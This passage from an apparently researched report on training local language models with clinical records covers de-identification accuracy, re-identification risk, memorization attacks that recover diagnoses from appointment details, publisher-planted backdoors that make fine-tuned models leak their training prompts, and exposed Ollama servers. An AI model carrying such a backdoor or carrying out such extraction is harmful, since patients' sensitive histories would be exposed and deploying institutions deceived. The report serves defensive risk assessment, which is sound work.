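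Results also vary between institutions. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-8B found 84.2% of identifiers in Dutch hospital notes but only 60.8% in Dutch primary care notes. A family practice that relied on the hospital figure would miss more than twice as many identifiers as it expected.

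Local shorthand is one cause of missed identifiers. Palacios and colleagues tested de-identification on 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. Two purpose-built tools found 75.9% and 80.1% of the identifiers, although the first ran without the list of each patient's details that it normally uses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best overall of the language models tested, found 96.0%. Many of the identifiers it missed only make sense locally, such as "TCH" for the hospital's name, the names of its buildings and staff pager numbers. When the team described these types of identifier in the instructions, the model found 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed.

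The language models also removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these items and found that all were real identifiers. So if a clinic tests its tool against a hand-marked sample, the sample may be missing some identifiers.

A small clinic shouldn't expect the same results from a local model. Palacios and colleagues ran their models through Amazon's cloud under a health-privacy contract, and most were far too large for an office computer. The smallest, GPT-oss-20B, cut its output short and did worse than either purpose-built tool.

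A clinic without machine-learning staff can improve its results by using its own patient register. The register lists every patient's name, birth date and record number, and software can search the letters for exact matches. DeidSharp can do this, but Burkin's test notes came without a register, so the reported results don't include the benefit. Someone who knows the clinic can also list its abbreviations, nearby care homes and staff nicknames.

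Replacing identifiers with realistic fakes hides the ones the tool misses better than masking does. A missed surname is obviously real when every other name in the letter is masked, but it doesn't stand out among invented surnames. Fakes also suit the clinic that wants a letter-writing model, because its model would learn to write letters with names in them, whereas the Munich models learned to write masks.

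### What notes reveal without the identifiers

De-identification removes details that identify the patient but leaves the medical history. Li and colleagues manually reviewed 200 outputs and found 30 identifiers that the automatic detector had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details. They chose only from outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records, so these counts don't show how often sensitive details appear in general.

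The count of 30 misses overstates the detector's failures, because 23 of them were the patient's sex, which is not one of Safe Harbor's 18 identifiers. The other seven were five dates or ages and two locations.

The other 98 details are more worrying for de-identification, because most would remain in the records even if the tool worked perfectly. Nineteen concerned a history of substance use or similar problems. Thirty-four concerned family members, mostly in statements such as a note that a daughter had provided the medical history. Another 36 were laboratory findings, clinical details or medications, and nine were about hospitals or physicians. Few of these details would identify a patient to a stranger, but someone who had already recognized the patient from other details could learn about a drinking problem.

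Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested how much de-identified notes still reveal about a patient's identity. They collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, and removed the identifiers with Philter, a widely used tool. They then trained a small language model to predict six facts from the cleaned notes: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note.

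The model predicted sex with over 99.7% accuracy. For borough, its AUC was 78.35%, compared with 82.78% for a model trained on notes with the identifiers left in. Removing the identifiers therefore eliminated little of the information about where patients lived. Even a model given only the diagnosis did better than chance, at 58.57%.

The researchers then used the predictions to look for individual patients. In their simulated attack, someone searches a patient database for everyone who fits the predicted facts and picks one person from that group at random. The chance of success is

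P(re-identification) = P(the patient is in the group) × 1/(size of the group)

Predicting more facts makes the group smaller, but each extra prediction could be wrong and exclude the patient. At the best balance, the attack identified the right person 0.34% of the time, or about once in 300 attempts. Always guessing the most common value for each fact succeeded 0.0091% of the time, so the notes made the attack about 37 times as effective.

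This attacker had considerable advantages, including a database of every patient and a large set of labelled notes from the same hospital to learn from. But a real attacker wouldn't need to choose at random from the group, and could search its members' social media accounts for someone who had mentioned an operation that month. Jiang and colleagues consider 0.34% a conservative estimate for this reason. They also apply the rate to the 278 million people in US cities and arrive at more than 800,000 exposed patients. That calculation is hard to defend, because a database of that size would put many more people in each group and make a random pick much less likely to succeed.

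The study assumes that the attacker already has the cleaned notes. Someone attacking a fine-tuned model would have to extract them first, and the Yale results suggest that this is difficult without a good part of the original text. If the notes had been de-identified, an attacker who succeeded would get a medical history but, in most cases, no name. The Yale study did not include a second model trained on de-identified records, so it does not show how much de-identification would have reduced the harm.

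Jiang and colleagues argue that perfect de-identification of clinical notes is impossible, because the medical content that makes a note useful also reveals something about the patient. They still call technical safeguards "a critical line of defense", and they want models fine-tuned on de-identified notes to have the same privacy protection as the notes themselves. The imagined clinic would therefore de-identify its letters before training, then keep the adapter as secure as the letters it was trained on.

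## Notes from 192 family practices and what an acquaintance could recover

In the Munich and Yale tests, an attacker needed part of a patient's record to get more of it. A former partner or coworker rarely has any of the record, but may well know which doctor the patient sees and when the last appointment was. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested how much someone with that kind of knowledge could recover from a model trained on family doctors' notes.

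The researchers, most of them at Stanford and MIT, started with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. They continued pretraining it for three epochs on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of 192 small US practices. The notes dated from 2019 to 2025, averaged 14 per patient, and still contained names and birth dates. Every patient's notes mentioned at least one of six sensitive conditions or events: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion. The team selected these patients because disclosure would harm them most.

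### What each attacker knows

The study compares six attackers, each of whom knows more about the patient than the one before. All six can only send prompts to the model and read its answers.

| What the attacker knows | Who might know it |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | A casual acquaintance, or a stranger who looks at social media and public records |
| The same facts and the patient's name | The same people |
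| The same facts, the name and part of the medication list | A pharmacist, a home caregiver or a relative who helps with care |
| Name, birth date, date of the latest visit, clinician and practice location | Billing staff, someone in the household, or anyone who sees an appointment reminder |
| Those appointment details and the reason for the visit | Someone with a leaked fragment of the latest note |
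| All of that and the doctor's account of the present illness | Someone with a longer fragment |

People close to a patient are realistic attackers. If/When/How's *Self-Care, Criminalized* (2023) documents at least 61 people in the United States who were investigated or arrested between 2000 and 2020 for allegedly ending their own pregnancy or helping someone else do so. Often an acquaintance or health care provider they had confided in reported them to the police. Police examined phones and online activity only after receiving a report.

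The attacker also needs access to the model, through a job at the practice, a copy of the weights or a chat box for patients.

For each attacker, the researchers gave the model the facts that attacker knew and had it write a clinical note about the patient. They first removed anything that would reveal the diagnosis. For example, before testing for HIV, they deleted HIV drugs from the medication list and left out patients whose reason for the visit mentioned HIV.

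### Separating memorization from guessing

A model can sometimes guess a diagnosis from a patient's age, gender and other medications. To find out how much of its accuracy came from guessing, the team tested the same model on patients whose notes were in the training data and on similar patients whose notes were not. For each diagnosis, they chose four groups of 100 patients, matched on age, sex and number of notes. Two groups came from the training data, one with the diagnosis and one without, and the other two came from outside it, split the same way.

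Anything the model has learned about family doctors' notes in general helps it equally with patients in the training data and patients outside it. Better performance on those in the training data therefore points to memorization, while equal performance means the model is probably guessing. The Munich and Yale studies made no such comparison. The two sets weren't perfectly matched, since their HIV-positive patients differed noticeably in the balance of men and women.

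Another AI model, GPT-5, labeled each generated note by whether it disclosed the diagnosis. A person checked 300 of these labels and found that 19 of the 51 positive ones were wrong, mostly because GPT-5 had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. The team then reviewed all 1,084 positive labels that were based only on symptoms and overturned 890 of them. The published results use the corrected labels.

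### What the model revealed

Ronaghi and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well diagnoses can be recovered. This is the same measure as the AUC in the membership inference attacks described earlier. For HIV, it is the probability that the model's output points more strongly to HIV for a randomly chosen patient with HIV than for one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for patients in the training data.

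| Attacker's knowledge | Abortion | HIV | Bipolar disorder | PTSD | Anxiety | Depression | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Public facts, name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Public facts, name, medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Appointment details | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
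| Appointment details, reason for visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Appointment details, reason for visit, account of illness | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Given only public facts about a patient, the model recovered diagnoses at about chance. With names and medications it did slightly better, but it did almost as well on patients outside the training data, so this was mostly guessing. With appointment details, the average AUROC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data than for those outside it. The difference was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV. On HIV, the model did no better than chance for patients whose notes it had not trained on.

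In 95.9% of the outputs prompted with the appointment details, at least 30 consecutive tokens matched the patient's own notes exactly. These outputs contained text from an average of 2.81 different notes, so details of one visit were enough to bring up text from others. At Yale, Li and colleagues used the same 30-token threshold, and their fine-tuned models reproduced text from only 2% to 5% of records when given 50 tokens of the original.

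Someone with a leaked fragment of the latest note recovered more text than someone with an appointment reminder, but on average did no better at recovering diagnoses. This may be partly because each note in this dataset opens with the visit details, so an attacker who supplies them reproduces the first lines of a training document. The prompts with public facts didn't resemble the start of a real note. The format of the prompt, as well as the facts in it, may therefore have contributed to the jump in leakage, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

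Depression was the hardest diagnosis to recover, and even with appointment details the result was not clearly better than chance. This may be partly because a standard template passage in these notes lists psychiatric symptoms, including depression, as absent. A model that reproduces the passage for a patient who has depression will wrongly list it as absent.

The AUROC figures exclude every output that didn't mention the diagnosis or left it unclear whether the patient had it. With appointment details, they cover only 76 of 200 patients for abortion and 62 of 200 for HIV. We calculate from the published figures that the model correctly disclosed 58 of the 101 abortions recorded in patients' notes and 31 of the 91 HIV diagnoses. It wrongly attributed an abortion to one patient and HIV to none. An attacker would therefore not learn of most HIV diagnoses, but a positive answer in this test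 was almost always right.

### Templates and copied text

Much of the text the model reproduced reveals nothing about anyone, because doctors fill notes with ready-made passages, such as a list of symptoms the patient doesn't have. When the attacker had appointment details, Ronaghi and colleagues classified 36% of the memorized tokens as template text. In the section that lists symptoms by body system, the share was about 87.5%, but the doctor's account of the present illness and the patient's medical history consisted mostly of revealing text.

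The team also searched all the training notes for each memorized passage. They found 45% of the passages in more than one patient's notes, and about 5% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. They conclude that counting exact matches substantially overstates the harm to patients. That is true of the templates, but a common passage can still be damaging. One of the paper's examples of text shared between patients is "major depressive disorder, single episode". If the model writes this in a note about a named person, it can expose that person's diagnosis, however many other patients share it.

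Copying within one patient's record is more dangerous. Doctors often start a new note by copying the previous one, so a line about an abortion in 2009 can reappear at every later visit. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly 3 million notes from one academic medical centre. The share of text in a typical note that was identical to the patient's previous note rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million notes duplicated earlier documentation. According to *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, copied text made up 50% of the notes written by doctors in training but only 17% of those written by their supervisors.

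A model trained on these notes processes the same sentence many times, even in a single epoch. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that when a passage occurred 10 times in web training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurred once. The increase may differ for clinical notes, but Tan and colleagues' experiment with planted identifiers also showed that repetition greatly increases memorization. In the family-practice study, 37.5% of the memorized passages that were revealing and unique to one patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Ronaghi and colleagues did not train a second model without the copies, so we don't know how much leakage the copying caused.

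A practice could remove repeated text before training. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes software that removes templates and keeps only the first occurrence of a copied passage. The software shortened the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients by 47.3%. In tests on other groups of patients, models extracted facts about as accurately from the shortened notes as from the originals. It works best when the records system stores where each passage came from, as some do, but it can also find repeated passages from the text alone.

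Cahoon and colleagues designed the software to save computing costs and did not test whether it protects privacy. It would probably reduce the privacy risk but can't remove it, since one copy of each sensitive fact stays in the notes. Doctors also edit the text they copy, and software that looks for exact repeats will miss some of the edited versions. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such near-duplicates also contribute to memorization.

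### Why a positive answer is less reliable for a rare condition

When the model was prompted with appointment details, 98% of its answers disclosing an abortion were correct, as were all of its answers disclosing HIV. The share of positive answers that are correct, called precision or positive predictive value, depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. About half of the patients in this test had the diagnosis in question.

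Suppose a model discloses a condition for 60% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and wrongly attributes it to 1% of those who don't (its false-positive rate). These illustrative rates are close to the study's results for abortion. The table shows what happens if an attacker asks about 10,000 people.

| | Half have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 5,000 | 100 |
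| Correct positive answers | 3,000 | 60 |
| People without the condition | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False positive answers | 50 | 99 |
| Share of positive answers that are right | 98% | 38% |

The model behaves identically in both columns. When the condition is rare, the people without it outnumber those with it by so much that even a 1% error rate produces more false answers than true ones. In general, with sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and prevalence p:

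precision = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

In the full training data, 7.7% of patients had an abortion recorded in their notes and 0.9% had HIV recorded. With the same illustrative rates, a positive answer about abortion would be right about 83% of the time. For HIV, that figure depends on a false-positive rate that the study is too small to estimate precisely. The model made no false HIV disclosures among 109 patients without HIV, but this could easily happen by chance even if the true rate were 1%. At that rate, fewer than a quarter of positive answers about HIV would be right, compared with about three quarters at a rate of 0.1%.

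The same problem affects membership inference. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), several attacks became less successful when the attacker had to pick out training records from a pool with ten outside records for every training record. One attack still identified a few vulnerable records with close to 100% precision, so some people can be exposed even when an attack's average success rate is low.

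Low precision mainly hinders an attacker who searches a whole town for people with HIV. An acquaintance usually asks about one person, often because they already suspect something. If a former partner thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman has had an abortion, the left-hand column applies, and a positive answer would make them 98% sure. False answers can also do harm, because someone who reads that a neighbour has HIV can't easily find out that the answer is false.

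### Why an older model revealed so little

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) ran a similar study, *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, with much more reassuring results. They trained BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words, on about 1.2 million notes from a Boston hospital. The notes had been de-identified, so the team gave the patients invented names, then tried to recover each patient's conditions from the name alone.

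BERT ranked the conditions a patient had above those they didn't with an AUC of 0.61. Listing conditions from most to least common, without any information about the patient, gave 0.93. Inserting the patient's name into every sentence of the training notes barely changed BERT's result. In another test, a classifier given BERT's internal representation of a patient's name did no better than chance at predicting whether the name had been in the notes.

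Both studies suggest that a name alone is a poor way to get at a record. Lehman and colleagues' attacker knew only a name, and Ronaghi and colleagues' model also revealed little to an attacker who knew only a name and public facts, with an average AUROC of 0.57. The two AUC figures measure different things, since one ranks conditions for each patient and the other ranks patients for each condition. The family-practice study found serious leakage only after it gave the attacker the appointment details, which Lehman and colleagues never tried. The results therefore don't establish that newer models are far leakier, although Lehman and colleagues did warn that larger models and models that write text might reveal more.

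### When the attacker already knows a lot

If a test gives the attacker too much information, it can also count as a leak something the attacker could easily work out. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, a project led from MIT. Their model, EHRMamba2, was trained on sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests, with no written notes. The researchers gave it a patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record, and checked whether it produced a sensitive diagnosis that they had removed from the prompt.

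Given only a patient's age, the model made no confident predictions. Given 50 codes, it flagged 202 cases as likely to involve a mental health diagnosis and was right about 72% of them, but it found only 11% of the patients who had one. Many of these correct predictions may have come from ordinary medical reasoning. In one case, the model predicted HIV after a laboratory result showed a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts for a 48-year-old with a history of falls, which is harder to explain from the prompt.

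To tell these cases apart, the researchers changed a personal detail, such as the patient's age, and ran the prompt again. A prediction that holds for people of similar ages probably reflects a general pattern, while one that disappears after a small change may mean the model memorized that patient. The predictions held for people of similar ages in the two examples the paper shows in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse.

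Marzyeh Ghassemi, a senior member of the team, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that there is very little risk of harm if an attacker needs the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests to extract anything, because someone with that much of the record has little reason to attack the model. This is a good reason to discount Yale's results for 500-token prompts, which contained more than half of an average record. The argument is weaker when the missing part is the sensitive part. For example, a physiotherapist may have a long referral letter about a patient's knee but no right to know that the patient has HIV.

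Ghassemi and Tonekaboni also worked on the family-practice study, and its results meet their own standard for a leak that matters. The appointment details contain no medical information, and many people could know them. Given those details, the model recovered diagnoses much better for patients in its training data than for other patients.

### How closely this resembles one practice training a model

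The notes are the closest match so far to a small clinic's files. The training used about 1 billion tokens of text and took nearly three days on four data-centre GPUs, a much larger project than a clinic would attempt. But each practice contributed an average of only 1,969 notes on 140 patients.

A model can memorize more from a small dataset than from a large one. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the coded records of 228,508 hospital patients. They added a random label, A or B, to each patient's record, which the model could predict better than chance only by memorizing it. For patients in the training data, the model recovered the labels with an AUROC of 0.549, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A model that the team deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients recovered them almost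 perfectly. If a practice trains a model for many epochs on a few thousand notes, the result could be closer to the second model than to the first.

The family-practice model had more opportunity to memorize than a carefully trained one would. Its loss on held-out notes was lowest after the first epoch and rose after each of the next two, but the published leakage results come from the model after the third epoch. A clinic that used early stopping would have kept the model from the first epoch, which probably leaks less. At Yale, though, models had already memorized records by the time their held-out loss was lowest.

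The training method matters at least as much. Training only on short answers, as the Munich team apparently did, would do much less to teach a model to connect a person's appointment details with their medical history than continued pretraining on whole notes does.

The researchers chose conditions that would reveal the worst harm, so their figures don't estimate the average risk. They trained the model only on notes about patients with sensitive diagnoses and left the identifiers in. De-identification would have removed most of the names and dates that the most effective prompts relied on. They also tested the model straight after continued pretraining, without the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Ronaghi and colleagues think this extra training could make the model less likely to reproduce notes word for word but more likely to answer direct questions about a patient.

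## Base models built to leak, and local servers open to the internet

In the tests described so far, an attacker needed to know something about the patient, such as part of the record or an appointment date. An attacker who published the base model may not need any such knowledge. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Tsinghua University and others) shows that a publisher can tamper with a model before release so that, after an institution fine-tunes it on private examples, the publisher can get it to reproduce the prompts from those examples.

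Acting as the publisher, the team trained a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, into four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It then acted as the institution and fine-tuned the models for five epochs on 5,000 new examples. One set of examples contained general instructions, and another added questions about finance. Acting as the publisher again, the team sent requests to the fine-tuned models and read only their answers.

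In the realistic setting, where the publisher knew nothing about the private examples, the team recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 prompts word for word. When the publisher knew which words the prompts began with and how often each one was used, the team recovered up to 94.9%.

The attack recovers the prompts but not the desired answers. The Tsinghua team was mainly concerned about companies whose carefully collected questions have commercial value. The imagined clinic's prompts are visit notes, so the attack would expose patients' names and histories.

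Nobody has tested this attack on medical records. A visit note of several hundred words is probably harder to reproduce exactly than a short question, though a partial copy could still do harm. In the experiments, most errors came near the start of a prompt, and a model that got the opening right tended to continue correctly. A long note may therefore be easier to reproduce than its length suggests.

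### Why the backdoor survives fine-tuning

This backdoor can survive fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The publisher trains the model to answer a secret request with the kind of text it has learned as training prompts. The backdoor isn't tied to any particular text, so when the clinic trains the model on its visit notes, the same request starts to bring up those notes. The clinic's examples contain nothing like the secret request, so training on them does little to weaken the model's link between that request and its training prompts.

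More training made the leak worse. The team scored how closely a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's outputs matched real training prompts, with 100 as a perfect match. The average score rose from 10.5 after one pass through the training data to 62.9 after ten, because the model had memorized the prompts better.

The backdoor accounts for most of the leakage. In one comparison, the team recovered 39.6% of the prompts from a tampered Qwen model and 9.1% from an untampered version.

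The team also tried several measures that an institution might take:

| Measure | Effect on the leak |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Little or none |
| Compressing the finished model to 8 bits per parameter | Little or none |
| Adding 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests | Little or none, if the attacker discards refusals and asks again |
| Differential privacy | Nearly stopped it, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6% |
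| Training only on the answers | Stopped it |

Differential privacy reduced quality much less in Munich, where the follow-up plans stayed almost as good, so the loss of quality seems to depend heavily on the task and the settings.

Training only on the answers is the easiest protection in the table to apply. It lowered the average match score from 29.8 to 5.2, below the 13.4 for an untampered model trained on whole examples. The paper treats this result as a condition for the attack and still concludes that no satisfactory defence exists, which is too pessimistic for a clinic that can choose the setting. The team had used a version of Hugging Face's training software that trained on every token by default. Training only on the answers would not protect private details in the answers, such as those in the clinic's letters.

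Testing the base model before use is much less reliable. Tampering didn't lower the models' scores on general tests of knowledge and helpfulness. Asking a model outright for its training data exposed the backdoor when the question resembled the secret request. But a publisher can choose a request that nobody would guess, and in that case the tampered model behaved much like an untampered one.

An earlier paper, *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024), showed that a publisher could make membership inference easier by tampering with a model before it was fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, the tampered language models and image-and-text models revealed much more about which examples had been in their training data. Unlike the Tsinghua attack, this one doesn't recover the text of the examples.

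### The publisher must be able to query the finished model

The backdoor in a tampered model does not send data anywhere by itself, so the publisher needs access to the fine-tuned version to collect anything. If the clinic runs the model on a machine that only its staff can use, the publisher gets nothing unless a staff member helps or a copy of the weights leaks.

A chat box on the clinic's website would give an attacker enough access, since the attack works through ordinary questions and answers. In the realistic setting, the team often recovered more than half of the prompts with up to 100,000 answers. Collecting that many at one every five seconds would take nearly six days, and anyone reading the server's logs would probably notice. If the clinic allowed 50 answers a day in total, it would take more than five years. A limit like this reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it, because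 the first few answers could already contain someone's notes.

The Tsinghua team built the tampered models itself and reports no case of a publisher doing this to real users. No such case appears to be publicly known, but a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary use could go unnoticed for a long time.

To check that a downloaded model is the file its publisher released, an institution can compare the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one on the publisher's official page. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so a match means nobody altered the file on the way. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (2025) recommends checking a model's hash or origin before running it.

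A matching hash can't rule out a backdoor planted by the publisher, because the official file would itself contain the backdoor. Many people download compressed copies made by third parties. A match then shows only that the clinic has the third party's file, and the clinic has to trust both the publisher and the third party.

A model's name is even weaker evidence of what the model is. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a scan of open AI servers by the security company Rapid7. On 1,190 of them, Rapid7 found models named after GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus, which were probably small models that someone had renamed.

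### How many local servers are open to the internet

A clinic can also give outsiders access by accident. Ollama, the program for running local models mentioned earlier, normally accepts connections only from the computer it is installed on. An office that wants several computers to share a model has to change this setting. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ollama in the Wild* that tutorials often tell users to accept connections from other machines, and that the standard instructions for Docker, a popular way of packaging software, have the same effect. Without a firewall, those machines can include any computer on the internet. Ollama has no built-in login, so a stranger who finds the server can use, copy or delete its models, or add new ones.

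Several groups have counted these open servers. Cisco's researchers searched Shodan, an existing index of devices connected to the internet. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) used the company's own scans from a single day. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (2026), a joint project with Censys, combined 293 days of scanning. Xu and colleagues scanned the internet daily for a year.

| Survey | Open Ollama servers found | How many answered or stayed online |
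|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2025 | 1,139 | 214 had a working model that answered |
| Censys, one day in September 2025 | 10,600, after removing about 10,500 likely decoys | About 1,500 answered a test question |
| SentinelLABS, 293 days | 175,108 | 36% appeared only once, and about 23,000 formed a lasting core |
| Xu and colleagues, February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 addresses over the year, 16,059 on the last day | 26.4% appeared on only one day |
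| Rapid7, in Cornelißen, 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | Rapid7 did not send any questions |

The largest figures are totals over many months. Internet addresses change, so the same server can be counted several times, and many servers were online only briefly. The single-day counts, which range from about 8,000 to 16,000, better indicate how many servers are open at once. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, relays an estimate by the security company Cyera of roughly 300,000 servers open at the time, which is hard to reconcile with any of the daily scans.

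Single-day counts can also be too low. Xu and colleagues checked only Ollama's standard port, the numbered channel where it normally accepts connections, but more than a quarter of the servers Censys found were on other ports. Xu and colleagues' daily count rose by 53% over the year. Rapid7's lower figure from November doesn't necessarily mean the number has fallen since, because the surveys used different methods.

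None of these surveys reports how many servers belonged to clinics, law firms or schools, or how many held models trained on private records. Many of the servers were probably experiments. In January 2026, about 6,400 servers a day listed a model with only 135 million parameters, which is too small to be much use for writing letters. But Cisco also found unusual models that their owners seemed to have trained or customized, and in some cases the model's name alone identified the owner.

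A computer in a clinic's back office is less likely to be exposed than a rented server. Office routers usually block incoming connections unless someone changes the settings, while a rented server often has its own public address. In Xu and colleagues' study, the five networks with the most exposure all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. Servers in offices and homes can still be exposed. SentinelLABS placed 32% of the servers it studied on telecom and residential networks.

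Other AI software besides Ollama is exposed too. Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed connection points for AI software, only 2% of which required a login.

### What strangers do on open servers

Strangers had left traces on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers in Rapid7's scan, or 54.8%. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare internet address rather than a named website. Some of the markers left in June were still there in November, which suggests that nobody was checking the list of models. On 55 servers, the traces pointed to attempts to read files such as stored passwords, but Rapid7 could not tell whether they had succeeded.

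Most visitors seem to be looking for usable servers rather than private records. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that a fraud-prevention company put online in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and the decoys received 426,832 requests in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests were only for information such as which models and software versions were available, and just 6% of the visiting addresses sent a request for a model to generate text. A clinic with an exposed server can therefore expect strangers to find it within a day, but it may take longer for one of them to look for patient records.

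Flaws in the software that runs a model can expose records even if the clinic never fine-tunes one. NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in Ollama that could let a stranger read parts of an open server's memory without logging in. The leaked data could include passwords for other services and the conversations of people using the model at the time, so the stranger might get patient notes that a doctor had just pasted in.

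Version 0.17.1, released on 25 February 2026 according to NewMaxx, fixed the flaw. NVD published its entry on 4 May, so a clinic that updated only in response to public warnings would have run the flawed version for more than two months after the fix was available.

Many servers never get such fixes. For each of five earlier flaws, Xu and colleagues found addresses running a version too old to include the fix and checked them again at the end of the study. At most 2.9% had upgraded, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared. Some of the servers that disappeared may have been updated and moved to a new address, but the low upgrade rate still suggests that people often set up a server and then leave it alone.

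A server can also be vulnerable without appearing in any scan. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a weakness in how NVIDIA's NemoClaw software connected to Ollama on Windows computers. A malicious web page could use that weakness to plant lasting instructions in a local model.

### When a tampered model runs on an open server

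An open server gives the publisher of a tampered model the access that the Tsinghua attack requires. The publisher can send as many requests as the hardware can handle, with no login and often with nobody watching. It would have little difficulty finding servers that might run its model, because an open Ollama server lists its models to anyone who asks. The Tsinghua team also showed that a publisher can design a model so that the publisher can still recognize it after someone has fine-tuned and renamed it.

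The publisher might not have to keep using the clinic's server. According to NVD's entry, a stranger could send a model file from an open server to a destination of their choice. If the clinic's fine-tuned model is on the server, a stranger could probably copy it the same way and query the copy without the clinic seeing.

All of this can happen only if the clinic chooses a model from a dishonest publisher, trains it on the prompts as well as the answers, and leaves the server open. Of these, only open servers are clearly common among people who run local models. An open server is dangerous even when the publisher is honest, because anyone who knows a patient's appointment details could try the method that worked on the family-practice model. Closing the server to outsiders is therefore more urgent for a clinic than worrying about who published its base model.

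## A hospital that kept records out of the model's weights

A model can't memorize records it never trained on. With retrieval, the records reach the model only in the prompt, when someone asks a question. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, chose this method for an assistant that answers questions about patients. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how the assistant works and who used it. The assistant runs Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, on the hospital's own server. Staff open it from inside Epic, the hospital's patient record system.

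### One question, from the chart to the log

Suppose a doctor in the emergency department wants to know whether a patient has ever taken blood thinners. The doctor opens the patient's chart in Epic and starts the assistant there. Epic issues an access token, a temporary pass that limits what the assistant can fetch based on the doctor's role, the selected patient and the assistant's own permissions.

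The software then uses the token to collect the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medications and vaccinations. It also gets a list of the patient's signed notes and reports, and drops those addressed to the patient or containing little information. It takes up to 20 of the rest, stopping at 50,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 words. The doctor can add other sources, such as medical literature and the Brussels health network, through which hospitals share documents. The software takes only the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from the network.

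All of this goes into one prompt with the doctor's question at the end. The doctor sees the model's answer above a list of the source documents, with links to the originals.

The hospital then saves the conversation, although the published accounts conflict about what it keeps. Griot and colleagues write in their article that no data persists outside the session. But Griot explains in a doctoral thesis on the same project, *A Methodology for Developing and Integrating Large Language Models*, that the hospital exports its database of conversations every day and keeps the backups for at least 30 years, to comply with rules on health data. The software also stores text from the Brussels network for 30 days so that it doesn't have to convert long PDFs again. The article's claim can therefore apply only to records fetched from Epic, and even those may remain in the saved conversation if an answer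 quotes them.

### Access, correction and deletion

Weights trained on records don't keep the records' access permissions. At Saint-Luc, the permission check happens before the model receives anything. If a user can't open a note in Epic, the software can't fetch it for that user. Rewording the question doesn't get around this, because the note is in neither the prompt nor the weights.

Corrections take effect quickly too. When a doctor fixes a wrong diagnosis in the chart, the next prompt contains the corrected version. A fine-tuned model could keep repeating the old diagnosis until someone retrained it.

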